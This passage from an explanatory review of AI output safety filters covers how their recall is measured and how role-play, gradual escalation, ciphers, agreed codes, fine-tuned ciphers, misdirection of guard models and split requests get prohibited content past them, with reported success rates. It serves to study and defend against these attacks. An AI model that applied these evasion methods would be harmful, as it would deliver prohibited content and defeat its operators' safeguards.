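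*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 42,899 model outputs, but took the labels from the prompts instead of labelling the outputs themselves. A filter that correctly passed a polite refusal could therefore be marked wrong because the request was harmful. For the separate training data, seven automated judges labelled about 563,000 exchanges. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For attacks that split a request into parts, it was 0.095.

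When Jeon and colleagues kept only the test outputs on which the seven judges largely agreed, the F1 score of their smaller filter rose from 0.547 to 0.800. They take this as evidence that noisy labels had lowered the score. Noisy labels probably explain part of the rise, but outputs that the judges agree on are also likely to be easier to classify, so some of the rise would have occurred even with perfect labels.

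If 2% of the texts labelled harmful are in fact harmless, a perfect filter scores 98%, and the test cannot distinguish a filter with 99% recall from one with 99.9%. That difference matters when attempts are repeated. Over a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at least one leak is 63% at 99% recall and 10% at 99.9%.

Small test sets cause the same problem. By a standard rule of thumb, if a filter misses none of *n* harmful texts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The comparison by Lenin and colleagues uses 200 harmful responses from HarmBench, a widely used test set. A filter that caught all 200 might still miss 1.5% of similar outputs, and at that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed is 78%.

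### What audits of working gates found

A filter with excellent recall can also perform poorly because of how the operator installed it. The most detailed audits available cover automated quality checks rather than safety checks, but the faults they describe are not specific to quality checks.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for restaurant brands. A language model judged the conversations, and a gate recorded whether each one passed. In one batch, people reading the transcripts found nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two. In another, readers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, and the gate had flagged none.

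The judge had flagged much more than that, and in 125 of 220 conversations it wrote a note about a suspected bug. None of these notes led to a failure, because the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. Testing the judge alone on candidate outputs would have credited it with catching many of these problems. The numbers come from one company's product and the batches are small (two out of nine is compatible with anything from 6% to 55%), but the missing connection does not depend on sample size.

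Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, examined 13 checks on an agent that builds small interactive programs on request. Only two clearly flagged broken programs more often than working ones, after a correction for testing 13 at once. Three never flagged anything. One check meant to detect blank screens caught none in a separate set of 90 programs that human reviewers had labelled blank.

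Xu also found that the system skipped certain checks when it considered a program unsafe to run, and then recorded the skipped check as a pass. Across four runs, this happened to 144 of 895 broken programs but only 1 of 972 acceptable ones. If *s* is the share of bad items that a check skips, its recall in operation is

$$R_{\text{operation}} = (1 - s) \cdot R_{\text{when run}}$$

With *s* at about 16%, even a perfect check could catch at most 84% of broken programs. Xu's labels are imperfect because they rely partly on the system's own AI judge and on users' complaints, but the formula applies to any filter. If a safety filter timed out on 16% of harmful answers, perhaps because they were unusually long, and the operator let those answers through, 99% recall in the laboratory would fall to 83% in use.

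Comparable evidence on safety filters is scarce. Xu notes that an independent audit of commercial moderation services used curated datasets, and that a study of real moderation traffic withheld the proportions of harmful and harmless content. Outsiders therefore usually have to rely on the developer's candidate-output test.

### What the test is good for

Developers have good reasons to keep running these tests, mainly that they can run the same texts through two versions of a filter and compare the results. A wrong label affects both versions, so it distorts the comparison less than it distorts either score. Cunningham and colleagues used their stored exchanges to find out how many layers a probe should read and over how many tokens to average its scores. Answering each of these questions with live red-teaming would have taken an impractical amount of human effort, since testing the finished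 system alone took an estimated 1,736 hours.

The tests also catch regressions, which are changes that make a filter worse at something it used to do well. Lenin and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by relabelling 19,033 borderline training responses as safe. The false-positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the filter had begun to classify whole topics as harmless. A test on stored outputs reveals such a mistake before it reaches users. Zhang and colleagues describe automated judging as a "regression floor" and also keep human review.

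An operator also needs a candidate-output test to set the filter's threshold, since there is no other practical way to estimate how many harmless texts the filter will block. The tester should choose one threshold for all the test sets, as an operator must. Lenin and colleagues found that picking the best threshold for each set raised the average F1 by about three points.

Even comparisons between versions can mislead developers who pursue the score for its own sake. In one round of development, Lenin and colleagues compared a corrected version of their filter with an equal blend of the corrected and original versions. The blend had a higher average F1 (81.0 against 76.3) but lower recall on the point where an answer turns harmful (47.6% against 72.6%). They released a blend, and advise operators who care more about stopping harm early to favor the corrected version.

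They had also written the corrective training data partly in response to errors on the same six test sets that supply the headline score. They kept the test texts out of training, but the filter was still trained on extra examples of the same kinds of item. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular human red-teaming as well.

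## Do role-play and gradual conversation get prohibited content past the filter?

Suppose the pupil asks the school's assistant to play a pirate captain who has stolen tomorrow's exam and likes to boast about it. The assistant has refused to give her the answer to question four, but it may give it when speaking as the pirate. In a slower version, she chats about how teachers write exams, moves on to the kind of question that might come up, and asks for the answer only in her ninth message. Both methods first change what the guarded model will write. They don't alter the output filter, which still has to check the reply.

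In 2024, Microsoft described a gradual method called Crescendo. According to Kumari, it uses a series of seemingly harmless questions to steer a model towards restricted content, and Microsoft said it could bypass safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. It works because a language model continues the text it is given, so an assistant that has already cooperated eight times in a conversation is likely to cooperate again.

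Newer tests suggest that framing may matter more than gradual conversation. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) found that many models that handle direct requests well become much less reliable when the same request is written in an unfamiliar literary style. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an automated attacker had several rounds against each of three models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three of the four successes it describes came in the first round, and the other came after the attacker reframed a refused request. This is weak evidence, with only five conversations per model. But *MT-JailBench* (2026) also warns that one multi-turn method may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget.

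### Fifteen thousand attacks on three secrets

The argument for output filters is that role-play and gradual conversation should not affect them. A story can lead the model to write a prohibited answer, but the filter checks the output text and can't be persuaded to let it through.

For a fixed list of secrets, the argument has some experimental support. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets (a token, a database ID and an escalation code) in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of the model attacked it with ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds, drawing on more than 40 strategies, role-play among them, and developing whichever had worked best so far. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself failed within 300 rounds. Written security rules lasted 49 rounds, and the toughest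 arrangement of instructions lasted 277. The output filter, which blocked any response containing a substring of the system prompt, let nothing through in a reported 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000, so the total may refer to each of the two configurations tested.)

The result of zero leaks is less impressive given how the researchers counted them. Their scoring program searched each response for the exact secrets, the bot's name and runs of at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt. The filter also searched for text from the system prompt, so it blocked nearly everything the scorer could have counted. If the model had paraphrased a secret or written it in code, the filter would have missed it and the scorer would have recorded no leak.

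The attacker also used these scores to decide which attacks to develop. An attack that drew out a disguised secret would have scored zero, so the attacker would have had no reason to pursue it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss reworded or encoded secrets, and they tested only single-turn conversations. They also report that some attacks on the other defences gained information from changes in the model's refusals. The model never stated the secret in those cases, so no search for the secret's text can stop such attacks.

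Half of the runs provide little evidence about the filter because they combined it with all the other defences, which kept every secret from appearing in full even without it. When Deep and colleagues removed the filter from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst scored 0.10 on a scale where one complete secret scores 0.30.

The experiment supports the narrow claim that persuading the model does not defeat an exact-match filter. If the model outputs "42" while playing a pirate, the school's word list will catch it just as it would without the role-play. The list won't catch the output if the pirate implies 42 by describing six chests with seven coins in each.

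### How a story can change a classifier's verdict

There is no list of prohibited text to match for weapons chemistry, so the filter has to be a trained classifier, whose output can depend on anything in the text. Most stories about poisoners are harmless, so the classifier may treat a narrative style as evidence that a text is safe. This is reasonable on ordinary traffic, but in a role-play attack, style predicts harm less well than it did in the training data. Suppose the technical content of an answer gives it a logit of 2, or an 88% probability of harm, and the narrative style subtracts 2.5. The probability falls to 38%, and a filter with a 50% threshold lets the answer through.

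Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured this effect without trying to fool anyone. They took 100 model responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as stories. Human annotation of the stories agreed completely with the original labels. Of the four open classifiers they tested, three missed more of the harmful responses in story form:

| Classifier | Harmful responses missed, original | Missed as a story |
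|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% |

Each response is worth two percentage points here, so WildGuard's rise comes from five responses. Llama Guard 3 didn't miss more, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless stories, up from 12%. Eiras and colleagues also found that WildGuard missed every harmful response when it was surrounded by harmless text. A streaming classifier would be less vulnerable to harmless text at the end, since it might already have stopped the answer.

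Rewriting a response always changes it somewhat, even when the labels closely agree. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by leaving 300 harmful replies unchanged and adding a fixed sentence or two before or after them, so a different verdict from the classifier could not be due to changes in the reply itself. A preface claiming an educational purpose caused Llama Guard 4 to pass 12.3% of the harmful replies it had previously caught. Running the filter again would not have helped much, because 11.9% got through on all three repeats.

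The same additions hardly affected gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before giving its verdict. No addition changed more than 1.2% of its correct verdicts, while 1.5% of its verdicts varied when it judged identical text repeatedly. A token refusal before the harmful text changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, but instructions to ignore tone and grade the content reduced this to 1.7%.

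Zhou and colleagues therefore seem right to treat the weakness as a property of particular classifiers. It also depends on the subject, since Llama Guard 4's errors under the educational preface were concentrated in privacy and disinformation, with none among the few replies on malware and hacking. Some additions backfired. Adding a moralising ending made Llama Guard 4 catch 16 harmful replies it had previously missed.

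In these experiments the researchers wrote the framing themselves. A real attacker has to get the guarded model to write it, but a model that has agreed to play a role will probably write it without being asked. Developers can train the filter on such answers. Lenin and colleagues report that a harmful response could get past an earlier version of their filter if a single refusal sentence came before it, and that they expanded the filter's training data to include responses that refuse and then comply.

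### Encoders and decoders under four kinds of attack

In a June 2026 study, Jeon and colleagues break down a filter's misses by how the attacker obtained the output. They compare two Ettin encoders that they fine-tuned with decoders, models that write their verdict token by token. The decoders include Llama Guard and several general-purpose models given grading instructions.

The test outputs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS 120B, which answered 1,400 prompts under four kinds of attack. The first sent the request unchanged. The second placed it in an academic, fictional or professional setting, the third escalated towards it over several turns, and the fourth split it into harmless-looking parts and had the model combine the answers. A smaller Claude model scripted all the conversations in advance, so it could not adjust them after a refusal. The table gives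 the percentage of harmful outputs that each filter missed.

| Filter | Direct request | Invented setting | Escalation | Split request | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin, 150 million parameters | 30.5 | 39.3 | 33.2 | 50.6 | 42.2 |
| Ettin, 400 million parameters | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 14.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58.3 | 53.1 | 61.8 | 54.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.8 | 63.2 | 74.8 | 67.1 | 65.8 |
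| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The fictional setting raised the encoders' miss rates by five to nine percentage points but had no consistent effect on the decoders. Gradual escalation made four of the five filters somewhat worse, especially Llama Guard 4. These effects were much smaller than the differences between filters, although the filters also differ in how readily they flag anything. Claude caught nearly all the prohibited content by flagging a quarter of all outputs, and about four in five of those flags were wrong by the test's labels. The larger encoder flagged 13.4% of outputs and the smaller one 4.8%, which explains some of the gap in their miss rates.

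All these rates are doubtful because of how the outputs were labeled. As the previous section explained, Jeon and colleagues took the labels from the prompts. Most of the prompts ask for something harmful, which is hard to reconcile with precision and recall figures that imply under 5% of the outputs counted as harmful.

Jeon and colleagues attribute the smaller encoder's 50.6% miss rate to its input, which includes the final question and answer but not the earlier turns in which the attacker assembled the request. That is plausible, but the larger encoder has the same input and missed only 11.6%, slightly less than on direct requests. The final answer in these attacks combines the parts, so a capable enough classifier may need only that answer. Measuring the effect of the missing turns would require running the same classifier with and without them, which the study did not do.

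### How much of the conversation a filter covers

In a gradual conversation, a filter sometimes can't judge a reply without seeing the earlier turns. Suppose the assistant has solved a practice equation with the solutions 7 and 42. Five messages later, the pupil asks which of them will be useful tomorrow, and the assistant replies, "The second one." No classifier could tell from the reply alone that it gives away the answer to question four. *GLiGuard* describes similar real cases among its filter's errors, such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators had labelled unsafe because they knew the rest of the conversation.

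Filters vary widely in how much text they check. GLiGuard's classifier processes each prompt independently. Lenin and colleagues' filter takes one prompt and one response, and they trained it on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, it scores one window at the start and another at the end, since an attacker could otherwise hide the harmful part after a long harmless passage. This roughly doubles the amount of text it can check, but it still misses the middle of a very long response.

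Accounts differ on how Llama Guard handles conversations. *TRACE* (2026) describes the original release of Llama Guard 3 as scoring individual messages, and adapts it to take the full conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes Llama Guard as classifying messages within a multi-turn template. Both descriptions can be true, because a filter can receive several messages and judge only one. For instance, the output template printed in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) includes the user's message but has the filter judge only the last reply.

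A longer window costs computing time. If a conversation has *n* turns of *m* tokens each, a filter that covers only the latest turn processes *mn* tokens in total. One that starts again from the beginning after every turn processes

$$m + 2m + \dots + nm = \frac{mn(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens, which is (*n* + 1)/2 times as many. That is 4.5 times as many for eight turns and 25.5 times for fifty. A decoder can save most of the repetition by storing its internal state between turns. An encoder can't easily do so, because each new token changes how it represents the earlier ones. But encoders start from a much lower cost: in one of Jeon and colleagues' speed tests, the smaller Ettin took 3.6 milliseconds per item and Llama Guard 4 took 718. A probe on the guarded model's activations gets the conversation almost for free.

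A filter can read a whole conversation and still misjudge it. Mishra and colleagues gave full transcripts to small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. They measured AUROC, the probability that a filter scores a random attack above a random harmless conversation, where guessing gives 0.5. Both filters scored about 1.0 on synthetic conversations. On 750 gradual attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats with the same number of turns, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and Llama Guard only 0.695. The attacks and chats came from different collections, so a filter might have separated them partly by topic. The attacks' own collection includes comparison items, but each has one user message while every gradual attack has three, so a program that only counted messages would score 1.0.

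A wider window also adds the attacker's story to the filter's input. The conversation may reveal that the pirate's treasure is an exam answer, but it may equally lead the classifier to misclassify the exchange as a harmless game. Filters that rely heavily on the prompt, as the first version of Lenin and colleagues' filter did, seem especially vulnerable to harmless-sounding prompts.

### The model's share and the filter's share

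For one attempt against an output filter, the chance of success is a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{model complies})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a role-play raises the model's compliance rate from 10% to 60% and the filter's miss rate from 5% to 15%. The attacker's success rate rises eighteenfold, from 0.5% to 9%, with a factor of six from the model and a factor of three from the filter. If the role-play had no effect on the filter, the success rate would still rise to 3%, so role-play helps an attacker even then, as long as the filter misses some prohibited content.

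Most published studies measure only one of the factors. *ADVERSA* and *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* measure compliance, while Zhou and colleagues and Eiras and colleagues measure misses on stored replies. Multiplying results from different studies would be unreliable, because the replies a model gives in character may be vaguer or better disguised than those researchers altered afterwards.

Anthropic's first test of its Constitutional Classifiers comes closer to answering this question, since it ran the same kinds of attack with and without the filters. Kumari's figures imply that about 5% of the attacks that worked on the unfiltered model also got past the filters. But that figure covers many kinds of jailbreak and measures the combined effect of the input and output filters.

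*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) makes a similar comparison with an attacker that searches for fluent prompts. Attacks succeeded 75% of the time when the only defence was a prompt encouraging the model to refuse, and 3% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter guard model. The paper discusses filtering in terms of prompts that pass, so the 3% can't be read as an output filter's miss rate either.

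## Can prohibited content be hidden from the filter by encoding or disguised wording?

Role-play and gradual conversation leave the prohibited answer in readable words, so a good enough filter can still recognise it. An attacker can also get the guarded model to disguise the answer. If the assistant gives the answer to question four as XLII, the school's word list won't catch it because it doesn't contain "42", but any pupil who knows Roman numerals can read it. If the assistant answers "pear", using the fruit code from an earlier example, a reader who doesn't know the code can't understand the reply.

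XLII gets through because the filter's list doesn't include Roman numerals, and the school can fix that by adding them. Improving the output filter won't stop "pear", because the filter checks a text by itself and the word's meaning is given in another part of the conversation.

### Text that anyone can decode

Foreign languages, Roman numerals and standard encodings for transmitting data all have public decoding rules. A filter can apply those rules before it classifies the text, or learn them from training examples. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimum standard for protecting AI systems, recommends that filters be able to decode common encodings and that text filters be used only as one layer among several, because obfuscation and indirect phrasing often get past them.

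A filter can also block encoded text without decoding it. Cunningham and colleagues mention in passing that Anthropic trains its input classifiers to block text that looks like a cipher (a rule for replacing letters or words with other symbols). This would cause few problems in a school, where pupils rarely need to write in cipher, but blocking all encoded data would be a nuisance for programmers, who work with it regularly.

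The best recent figures come from Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026), which tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them using ciphers, against the company's deployed exchange classifier. Most got almost nothing past it, but some complex ciphers got through 52% to 92% of the time. These rates come from only 25 harmful questions. They also count every exchange the classifier didn't block as evasion, even if the model refused or garbled its answer, so the share of real bypasses was probably lower.

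One reason complex ciphers may get past a classifier is that it is usually a weaker model than the one it guards. In an audit of transcripts, Zhu and colleagues found four ciphers that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode but Claude Haiku 4.5, the basis of Anthropic's larger classifier, could not. Fine-tuning may have taught the classifier to recognise such ciphers, or to flag them without decoding them, but the classifier can't be relied on to understand everything the guarded model writes.

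In principle, encoding or disguised wording shouldn't hide content from a probe on the guarded model's activations, because the probe uses the model's own interpretation of the text. But *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of about 0.6, little better than guessing, on five ciphers that the model could not interpret. The low score is less of a concern because the model also can't answer requests it can't interpret.

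### A code agreed in the conversation

Suppose the exam is multiple choice, with four options per question. The pupil tells the assistant to represent each option with a different fruit, and it replies with a list of ten fruits. Another pupil asks for ten days of dessert suggestions from the same four fruits and happens to get the same list. The output filter receives identical text both times, so it must either block both lists, including the dessert plan, or let both through, including the exam answers.

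This holds however accurate the filter is on ordinary answers. Let *R* be its recall on the disguised answers and *F* its false-positive rate on innocent texts of the same kind. Then

$$R \le F + \delta$$

where δ is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, a measure of how far their probabilities differ. It is 0 if both kinds are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if they never produce the same one. A perfect disguise has a δ of 0. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of fruit lists then catches at most 0.1% of the leaks, even if it catches 99% of answers in plain English. A clumsy disguise gives the filter something to work with. Seven pears in a row would be an odd dessert plan.

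Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, proved a broader version. They assume that if a filter must block a text, it must also block any reversible rewriting of that text that the user knows how to undo. If a policy permits some texts and prohibits others, some reversible rule will turn a prohibited text into a permitted one. The filter can't determine from the output whether the user knows that rule, so to be consistent it must block the permitted text too. The only consistent policies are therefore to block everything or to block nothing.

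The proof assumes that the model can carry out any rule the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that language models make mistakes at this, although tools such as code interpreters help. They add that a real attacker may not know in advance which texts the filter permits. The consistency rule is also stricter than most operators need. The school can reasonably let fruit lists through if hardly any of them are codes. The theorem shows that a filter can't be certain an output hides nothing prohibited by checking the output alone. It doesn't establish how often filters would fail in practice.

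### Checking the reply against the request

The pupil has to explain her code to the assistant somewhere, usually in the same conversation. An exchange classifier uses this context by first checking the prompt alone, then checking each new batch of output tokens together with everything that came before. Caching the work already done on the prompt reduces the computation needed. Because the two identical fruit lists come from different conversations, the classifier can block one and pass the other.

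Anthropic adopted this design after attackers got past its older classifiers by having the model replace sensitive terms with innocuous ones. Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs by paying red-teamers to attack them and counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that work on more than five of eight questions. The intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

| Design | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
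|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |

Anthropic says in its public summary that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. That is a fair description of the two rates, but two vulnerabilities are very few to estimate a rate from. The intervals treat the discoveries as a Poisson process, in which independent events occur at a constant average rate. If a campaign finds *n* vulnerabilities, the lower limit μ_L and upper limit μ_U for the expected number satisfy

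$$\sum_{k=n}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-\mu_L}\mu_L^k}{k!} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{n} \frac{e^{-\mu_U}\mu_U^k}{k!} = 0.025$$

For 13 vulnerabilities the limits are 6.9 and 22.2, and for 2 they are 0.24 and 7.2. Dividing these limits by the number of queries gives the intervals in the table, which overlap almost completely.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, so the difference needs a direct test. The exchange classifier's campaign had about 25% of the queries, so if both designs were equally robust, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have about a 25% chance of turning up there. Two or fewer would turn up there about one time in four. Adding the two later systems, which also use exchange classifiers, makes the evidence of a difference somewhat stronger. Together the three had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and under equal robustness a result that good would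 occur about 4% of the time. But Anthropic had changed the questions, the bounties and the underlying classifiers by the time it tested the later systems. The discoveries also aren't fully independent, since one red-teamer may find several variants of the same attack.

The two systems also guarded different models, which weakens the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier work found that the robustness of the whole system depends mostly on the classifiers. They may be right, but a more capable model is also better at following a complicated code, which would have made outputs harder for the exchange classifier to classify. The difference in classifier size seems more troublesome. The older output classifier was smaller than Claude Haiku 3.5, while the exchange classifier was a fine-tuned Haiku 3.5, so some of the improvement could come from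 using a larger model rather than from access to the request. Running the same classifier with and without the request would separate the two effects.

The discovery times also favour the exchange classifier. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions from the older design, which took an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates. They found only one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, though a single case is again very weak evidence.

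There is still good reason to prefer the exchange classifier. The fruit example shows that an output-only filter must fail on some disguises, but that argument doesn't apply to a filter that also sees the code being agreed on. However, adding the request to the input makes it easier to end up with a classifier that ignores the answer, as the first filter built by Lenin and colleagues largely did. To correct this, they trained the next version on 106,043 extra examples and labelled each harmful response token by token from the point where the harm begins.

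### A code the model learned in training

An exchange classifier still misses a cipher that the model learned outside the conversation. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, and a customer can use those examples to teach it the cipher. Later conversations then contain only ciphered text, with no explanation of how to read it.

Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested defences on versions of Llama 3.1 70B that had learned seven different ciphers. OpenAI's moderation filter caught none of the harmful messages in six of the ciphers and 0.2% in the seventh. A Claude model told to watch for hidden messages caught all of them in five ciphers. In the other two, where the ciphered text looks like ordinary language, it caught 80.7% and 45.8%.

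A linear probe on the fine-tuned model's activations caught between 96.8% and 100% of cases, including on three ciphers that were not in its training data. The probe needed some ciphered examples in training, because a probe trained only on plain text generalised poorly, but one family of ciphers was enough for a large improvement.

These results may not show that the probe detects harm, because the test had no harmless messages in cipher. A probe that only detected ciphered text would have scored just as well. Such a probe might still satisfy an operator whose honest customers have no use for ciphers. Youstra and colleagues also did not test the probe against anyone trying to fool it.

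### What the disguise costs the attacker

A model that has to write in code has less capacity left for the question, or so the usual explanation goes. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a definition:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy under the jailbreak}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

The second accuracy counts only questions that the model answers, so refusals don't affect it. Nikolić and colleagues trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, whose answers they could check, and then jailbroke the models. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and it was not clearly related to how often a jailbreak worked.

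By this formula, the tax was 56% for the attack that lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 32.3%, and 34% for the attack that lowered it to 49%. The first left about 15% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second left about half. Both attacks also split up the request, so the loss isn't due to disguise alone.

Studies disagree about whether this loss will shrink as models improve. Nikolić and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that larger models did not lose less accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in May 2026, when they tested five Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice biology and science questions. Averaged over all jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, and Opus 4.6 with its longest thinking time lost 7.7%.

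The studies may be less contradictory than they look. Most of the largest losses of accuracy in the earlier one came from attacks in which another model rewrites the request, and a more capable model can't recover details lost in the rewriting. Most of the jailbreaks in the later one were ciphers, where success depends on decoding, which stronger models do better. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues audited, the correlation between decoding success and accuracy was 0.79.

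But the 7.7% average understates the loss for an attacker who has to get past a good filter, because it includes many simple jailbreaks that Anthropic's classifier blocks nearly every time. The complex ciphers that often evaded the classifier reduced the model's ability by roughly a third. The loss was also greater on questions that require reasoning (21.8% on GPQA Diamond, averaged over all the models) than on questions that mostly require recall (12.0% on a set of biosecurity questions). In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, selected jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average.

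Even a small loss of accuracy compounds for a non-expert who needs ten correct answers in a row. If the model normally has an independent 90% chance of getting each step right, a 7.7% relative loss of accuracy lowers the chance of getting all ten right from 35% to 16%, and a loss of one third lowers it to 0.6%. Asking each question several times and comparing the answers would recover some of the loss, but it would also give the filter more chances to catch the attacker.

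So disguise still seems to reduce a model's ability, at least when the filter is good enough to require an elaborate disguise, but it would be unwise to count on this. Zhu and colleagues report that an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which leaves the question unaltered, got 92% to 100% of exchanges past the classifier and reduced the guarded models' ability by less than 5%. They advise developers not to assume any meaningful loss when arguing that a model is safe to release. Their evidence is limited to one family of models and to harmless multiple-choice questions, and picking the right option is easier than writing out a long procedure. But those limits are reasons to measure the loss for each new model, and the trend among the Claude models gives no reason to expect it to grow.

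### Guards that judge the wrong text

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) showed that an attacker can make some guard models judge text other than the text they are supposed to judge. The filters described so far all judge the correct text.

Most of the defences in the paper protect Shieldstral, a guard model with 3 billion parameters. The most obvious defence is to mark where the untrusted content starts and ends with special tokens that users cannot type. The markers alone did not help, because the guard had not been trained to interpret them. Attacks succeeded 76.8% of the time with the markers and 75.0% without them.

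Training worked much better. Kanwat had the original guard score each training example as a whole and each of its parts separately, then trained the new guard towards the highest score. If the original guard gives the whole text 0.02 but one part of it 0.98, the new guard learns to give the whole text 0.98. The attacks' success rate fell to between 0.8% and 1.6% on kinds of attack that Kanwat had kept out of training. A guard trained instead to reproduce only the score of the original text learned to ignore whatever the attacker had added. It flagged 0.8% of cases in which the harm was in the added part, while the guard trained on the highest score flagged all of them.

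Two defences that need no training stopped every familiar attack but let through about 23% of the unfamiliar ones. One of them, which searches for suspicious patterns, also led the system to flag 58.6% of a set of harmless structured texts such as forms and chat logs, while the trained guard flagged 5%. Training caused a larger increase in false alarms on Llama Guard 3, where the rate for harmless text that resembled an attack rose from 2.4% to 22.5%.

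An adaptive attacker undid most of this. Kanwat ran an automated search that could query the guard up to 300 times per item and see its exact score each time. It beat the trained guard on 47 of 50 items, and on 34 of 50 when the guard also had the boundary markers. Few products show users the filter's score, so an attack would be harder for an outsider. The tests also used harmful requests, whereas an attacker facing an output filter would first have to get the guarded model to write the misleading text. But on 26 of the 47 items, the search could also succeed by adding ordinary harmless text that contained nothing to misdirect the guard. Training a guard to judge the right text does not fix that weakness, which resembles the one Eiras and colleagues found when they surrounded harmful responses with harmless ones.

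## Can permitted pieces add up to prohibited content?

A pupil can also work out the answer to question four without the assistant writing it, in plain words or in code. Suppose the exam is multiple choice, and she has heard that the options for question four are 35, 36, 42 and 48. She asks which times table to revise for that question, and the assistant suggests the seven times table. In a new conversation, she asks whether any answers in the exam are odd, and it tells her that none are. Only 42 fits both replies. The school's rule forbids revealing the ten answers, and neither reply reveals one, so a filter that passes both has applied the rule correctly.

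### The unit of judgement

A filter's unit of judgement is the amount of material it assesses for each verdict. From smallest to largest, the units are a passage of output, an exchange (a prompt and its reply), a conversation, an account (everything one user has asked), and a group of several accounts or several companies' models. Correct verdicts on small units don't guarantee a correct verdict on the larger unit they form. A filter would need to judge the pupil's whole account to connect the two replies she received, and even that would not be enough if a friend had asked the second question.

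People may split up a harmful project without trying to fool anyone. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had reportedly asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not directly asked how to build a bomb.

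Deliberate splitting can be effective too. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) divided two harmful projects into parts. The average success rate across nine models rose from 18.7% when one prompt contained all the parts to 37.4% when each part had its own conversation. Two models showed no meaningful rise.

### Pieces that the model puts together

Some attacks split a prohibited request into pieces within a single prompt and leave the model to reassemble it. The input filter may miss the request because no piece is prohibited by itself. But the model's answer is still prohibited content, so the output filter has a fair chance of catching it. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes splitting a request in this way from collecting permitted answers.

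Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often become detectable once the model begins to respond, because the reassembled pieces tend to resemble the ciphers that Anthropic's classifiers have learned to block. This was one reason they adopted an exchange classifier. Jeon and colleagues' results on split requests are consistent with this, at least for a capable filter. An attacker can still ask the model to disguise the reassembled answer, but then faces the difficulties described in the previous section.

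### Pieces that the user puts together

When the user combines the answers herself, the prohibited conclusion may never appear in any output. Glukhov and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much the answers together raise her confidence in it. If she gives the prohibited answer a probability of $p_{\text{before}}$ at the start and $p_{\text{after}}$ once she has the replies, the leakage is

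$$L = p_{\text{after}} \cdot \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

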